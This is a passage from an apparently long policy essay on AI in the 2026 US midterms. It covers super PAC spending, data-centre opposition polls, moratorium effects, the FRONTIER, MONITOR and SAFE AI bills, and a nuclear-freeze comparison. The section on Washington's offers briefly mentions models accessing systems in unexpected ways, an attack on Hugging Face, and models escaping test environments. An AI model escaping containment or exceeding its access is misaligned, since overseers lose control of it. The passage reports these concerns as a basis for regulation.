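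Newsweek tried to measure AI's effect through politicians' records rather than groups' spending. It had scored every member of Congress on AI, from sceptic to "booster", and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. That would be striking if few surviving Republicans were boosters, but judging it requires knowing how many Republicans in close districts were. If most were, we would expect most of the defeated members to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote.

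Past research gives some reason to doubt that the advertising changed many congressional results. In 2018, political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no persuasive effect, on average, in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't follow a party label. On that evidence, Leading the Future's $8 million probably had more effect in New York's primary than its $4.8 million had in South Carolina.

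### Rival accounts of AI's role

Commentators agree more than their headlines suggest. Hashim wrote that AI played a role but didn't seem to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions. This distinction is useful because AI was plainly prominent in the campaign, but its effect on voters' decisions is much harder to establish.

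Other accounts give AI a larger role in the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Reason argues that an electorate hostile to data centres punished Trump for praising them, although it also calls it silly to explain such a lopsided result by a single issue. Both accounts could be true of some voters even if AI did not decide which party won.

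The groups that spent money have reasons to prefer particular explanations of the results. Carson said Public First had "showed our might", but its Republican candidates' results do little to support that. Industry groups complain that safety groups claim credit for victories that had other causes. The results by party support this complaint, but a landslide also gives Leading the Future an excuse for its own defeats. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

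Politicians' beliefs about why candidates won or lost could matter as much as the actual reasons. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs now that the PACs' candidates have lost. If he is right, the elections weakened the threat that the Fairshake model depends on, even if AI changed very few votes. Leading the Future, which says 2028 "will show who actually cares", still has more than $20 million and plans to spend again.

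## Does anger about AI lead to the safety measures advocates want?

Public anger about AI has probably helped to put three serious safety bills before Congress, but most of that anger concerns things the bills would hardly affect. A government could lower electricity prices, protect children from chatbots and block a data centre without making the most advanced AI models any less dangerous. Safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with people who have these complaints.

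### What voters are angry about

Safety advocates want testing, outside audits and limits on dangerous models, but none of these would lower electricity bills. Regulators could lower bills by making data centres pay for the power lines and generators they need, which wouldn't make the models any safer. Safety testing doesn't protect jobs either, since a more reliable model may be better at replacing workers.

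Children's chatbots are closer to the advocates' concerns, because a company has to test a chatbot to know what it will say to a distressed teenager. But that test wouldn't reveal whether the model could help someone design a virus. Anger about corporate power leads most directly to audits and legal liability, because both make companies accountable to outsiders.

Worry about electricity bills is the easiest of these to measure. In January 2026 the polling company Public First asked 2,093 American adults for Politico about a new data centre near their home, and how they would feel if it raised their bills. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, gives these results:

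| Added to the monthly bill | Support for a local data centre |
|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 37% |
| $5 | 23% |
| $50 | 12% |

Support for the project fell 14 points with the first $5 of cost, but only another 11 with the next $45. Many supporters probably had no strong reason to want a data centre, and changed their minds at the first mention of a cost. Many people also knew little about data centres. According to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026), 36% neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. About a quarter didn't know what one was or described it wrongly, for example as a place to play virtual-reality games.

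A survey led by Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard found that worries about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Data center companies could therefore solve only part of the problem by paying more for their power, which Microsoft has said it supports.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cover a $5 rise in monthly bills for more than 160 years, so most of them wanted far more than compensation for a small increase. Another 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The question was hypothetical, so people could name any figure. Even so, paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized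 county would cost $240 million. A company spending billions on a site could afford that, so it might be able to buy local consent without changing its models.

Opposition to local data centres grew quickly during 2026. In June, 65% of respondents to a University of Virginia poll opposed one, compared with 28% in Politico's January poll. The university's question mentioned AI, which may explain some of the gap, but opposition also rose in Politico's own polling. By July, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

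Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of data centre opponents in a June poll by the firm Milltown knew of one near their home. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data centre would support another one, compared with 31% of people living at least 20 miles away. People who dislike data centres may avoid living near them, but noise and water use can't be the whole explanation for the opposition. Merchant argues that voters see data centres, economic inequality and billionaires' election spending as connected. If he is right, much of the anger is about who holds power, which is closer to what safety advocates want but still some way from a demand for testing models.

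### Would a data centre moratorium slow AI down?

In Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium, or temporary ban, on building data centres, and 16% opposed one. By late October, New York was the only state to have passed one, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the midterms that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

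The effect on AI depends on how much of that construction moves elsewhere. Suppose capacity would otherwise double in a year, and that it returns to that rate once the moratoria end. The delay in years is then

1 − log₂(1 + g)

where g is the growth that still happens during the year. If moratoria stop 45% of the growth and none of it moves, g is 0.55 and the industry falls a little over four months behind. If developers build 80% of the blocked capacity in other states or countries, g is 0.91 and the delay is about three and a half weeks.

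Developers with enough money often don't need to move their projects elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) finds that campaigns mostly defeat speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build.

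A shortage of computing power might not slow the most advanced models much either. A company could put tighter limits on its free chatbot before cutting back a training run it expected to decide the race. Smaller companies and universities could lose more than OpenAI or Google. A national moratorium on the largest data centers would be harder to avoid than a patchwork of local bans, but some of the work could still go abroad.

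Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centres, doubts that the backlash will help safety by itself, though he sees it as a chance to get more people thinking about AI. He warns safety advocates not to spread the false statistics behind some of the backlash.

Data center moratoria illustrate the complaint that popular pressure produces crude rules, because they can treat a building that stores hospital records like one that trains a superintelligence. A state could make its moratorium less crude by exempting developers that accept outside safety audits. Public anger about data centers would then give the state some influence over the AI models inside them.

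### What Washington has offered since September

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

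In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

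The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company could miss every deadline without breaking the law.

Congress had done less by the autumn. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate proposals included a kill switch for AI systems and a ban on superintelligence, but senators said none of the proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

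After the midterms, members of Congress proposed stronger rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised her FRONTIER Act. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she writes that the new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers and require companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. It would also let the government order particular fixes or pause a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act go further in some ways. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to FAI, a technology think tank.

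Anthropic also wrote a bill, and in October Politico published a draft that the company had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the original FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

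Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced AI. Hashim does praise its provisions on company security, models that escape their test environments and AI that does AI research.

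The table shows which public concerns the main provisions address.

| Provision | Where it appears | Concern it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors or evaluators | White House accord (voluntary), FRONTIER, MONITOR, Anthropic's draft | Losing control of AI; distrust of companies |
| Government testers inside companies | SAFE AI | Losing control of AI; distrust of companies |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Dangerous models |
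| Power to stop a dangerous model | FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE AI; Anthropic's draft through a court | Dangerous models |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | AI moving too fast |
| Liability when AI harms others unintentionally | SAFE AI | Corporate power |
| Reports of near misses | FRONTIER | Corporate secrecy |
| Help with electricity bills, jobs or children's chatbots | Not a main provision of any | The most common everyday complaints |

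Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit its pace directly. Hashim and colleagues say the bill could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI may become fully able to improve itself during 2027.

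Trahan reads the midterms as a mandate for rules on AI, although the size of the Democrats' victory makes that hard to show. She writes that people also want to know whether their jobs will exist in five years and who is responsible if an AI agent hurts them. The SAFE AI Act addresses responsibility, but none of these bills does much to address jobs.

### Should advocates build a broad movement?

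Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing allies for the advocacy group Humans First, wants safety advocates to join people angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that safety advocates on their own will never match the industry's money and influence, and that the people AI hurts most will fight hardest. He thinks their complaints stem from a problem that also worries safety advocates, which is that a few executives and investors have enormous power and nobody to restrain them.

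John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". The evidence suggests that campaigning directly on extinction attracts limited support. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. The coalition that defeated federal preemption in 2025 needed musicians, governors and children's groups as well as safety advocates.

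Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the opposite case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argues that a movement needs a fixed demand, while useful AI rules keep changing. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been out of date. Members also need to see progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expects easier causes, such as the environment or hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

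He also fears that a movement would damage existing support. If politicians learned that donors had built it, they might dismiss all public concern as "astroturf" (a fake grassroots campaign). He prefers narrow groups that clearly represent somebody, such as Encode, which has campaigned for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children.

The three bills of late 2026 are some evidence against Leicht's fear that other causes would push out catastrophic risk, because all three deal mainly with dangerous models despite intense populist anger about AI. But legislators wrote them after a summer of alarming incidents, and Trahan revised hers after months of feedback from interested groups, so a mass movement may have had little to do with them. Leicht's worry about demands has held up better, because the most popular demand, a halt to data centres, is a poor way to target dangerous models.

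### Can AI safety stay bipartisan?

Public First concentrates on catastrophic risk and supports candidates in both parties. This approach suits the vote thresholds in Congress. If the Democrats have 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so with 56 senators and 261 representatives they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

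Stronger bills have attracted fewer Republicans so far. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) reports that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original bill in July. In early December, Obernolte, the original bill's leading Republican, was still discussing the revised version with Trahan but had not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter.

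Meanwhile, Democrats have been making AI their own issue. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology on X by 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between the start of the year and mid-October. Tomorrow Together, one of the populist groups from the midterms, is spending $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

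Party loyalty can change people's answers to poll questions. In Politico's January poll, 49% of Harris voters supported building more data centres, but only 28% did when the question described this as Trump's push to develop AI. The second question added AI as well as Trump, so the mention of AI may also have contributed to the drop. Republicans might similarly turn against safety rules if they came to see them as a Democratic cause.

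That hasn't happened yet. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, calls AI a rare issue on which voters in both parties want regulation. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has been among the loudest supporters of state AI rules. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran has urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Competition between the parties can help a cause if each tries to outdo the other. But as long as Trump can veto bills, advocates who make AI safety a purely Democratic issue will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him.

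### Should advocates support the most careful developer?

Some advocates would rather help whichever AI company they trust most. Anthropic has long argued that being a leading developer gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to push for strong rules. Scott Alexander's case for keeping careful companies ahead also depends on those companies behaving well when it matters. Anthropic has done some of what this strategy requires by endorsing California's SB 53 and paying for much of Public First's work.

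The draft bill is evidence against the strategy. Hashim thinks it puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its concern for safety, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. He also thinks Anthropic is protecting itself from an administration that has targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz, who concludes that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against the company more than it worries about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Advocates may therefore get more from a careful company if they remain free to criticise it.

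Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* argues that the safety talk from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's political allies is mainly marketing, and urges organisers to campaign against concentrated wealth and power instead. Company money is a good reason to read a bill closely, but a rule that binds its own sponsor can still be good. For example, requiring outside evaluators licensed by the government would constrain Anthropic too, while letting evaluators certify themselves would suit every developer.

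### Does campaigning encourage violence?

In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". A few days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, Platformer reported. The man arrested for the second attack had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

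People who hear that AI companies may kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified. Campaigners have sometimes made that conclusion more likely. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

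Platformer replies that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws. Transformer adds that decades of climate campaigning, much of it warning of catastrophe, have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. People would still hear warnings about AI if campaigners stopped making them, since Altman himself has written that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

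Two attacks are too few to tell whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely. The one in Indianapolis was apparently about a data centre, so avoiding talk of extinction wouldn't remove the danger. Campaigners can reduce that danger by directing people towards particular laws and votes rather than individual executives.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s was a broad movement with a simple demand. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Churches, unions and town councils took up the idea. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

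In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and the freeze never happened. But in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards arms control, while other historians give more of it to Gorbachev.

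The freeze resembles the campaign for AI safety in that most Americans supported it, the president opposed it, and it would have worked only if a rival power also agreed. But governments controlled every nuclear weapon, so two leaders could decide to destroy some of them. AI developers have their own money and customers, and a commercial reason to continue. Satellites could also count missile silos, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing.

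The freeze campaign also directly targeted the weapons people feared. Advocates would follow its example more closely if they asked voters to support limits on dangerous models instead of a ban on data centres, which doesn't target those models directly. The campaign's history suggests that even if advocates failed to get those limits, they might make a reluctant president more willing to negotiate. But the treaty came more than five years after the New York rally, and safety advocates have about one year if Clark is right about how soon AI could improve itself.
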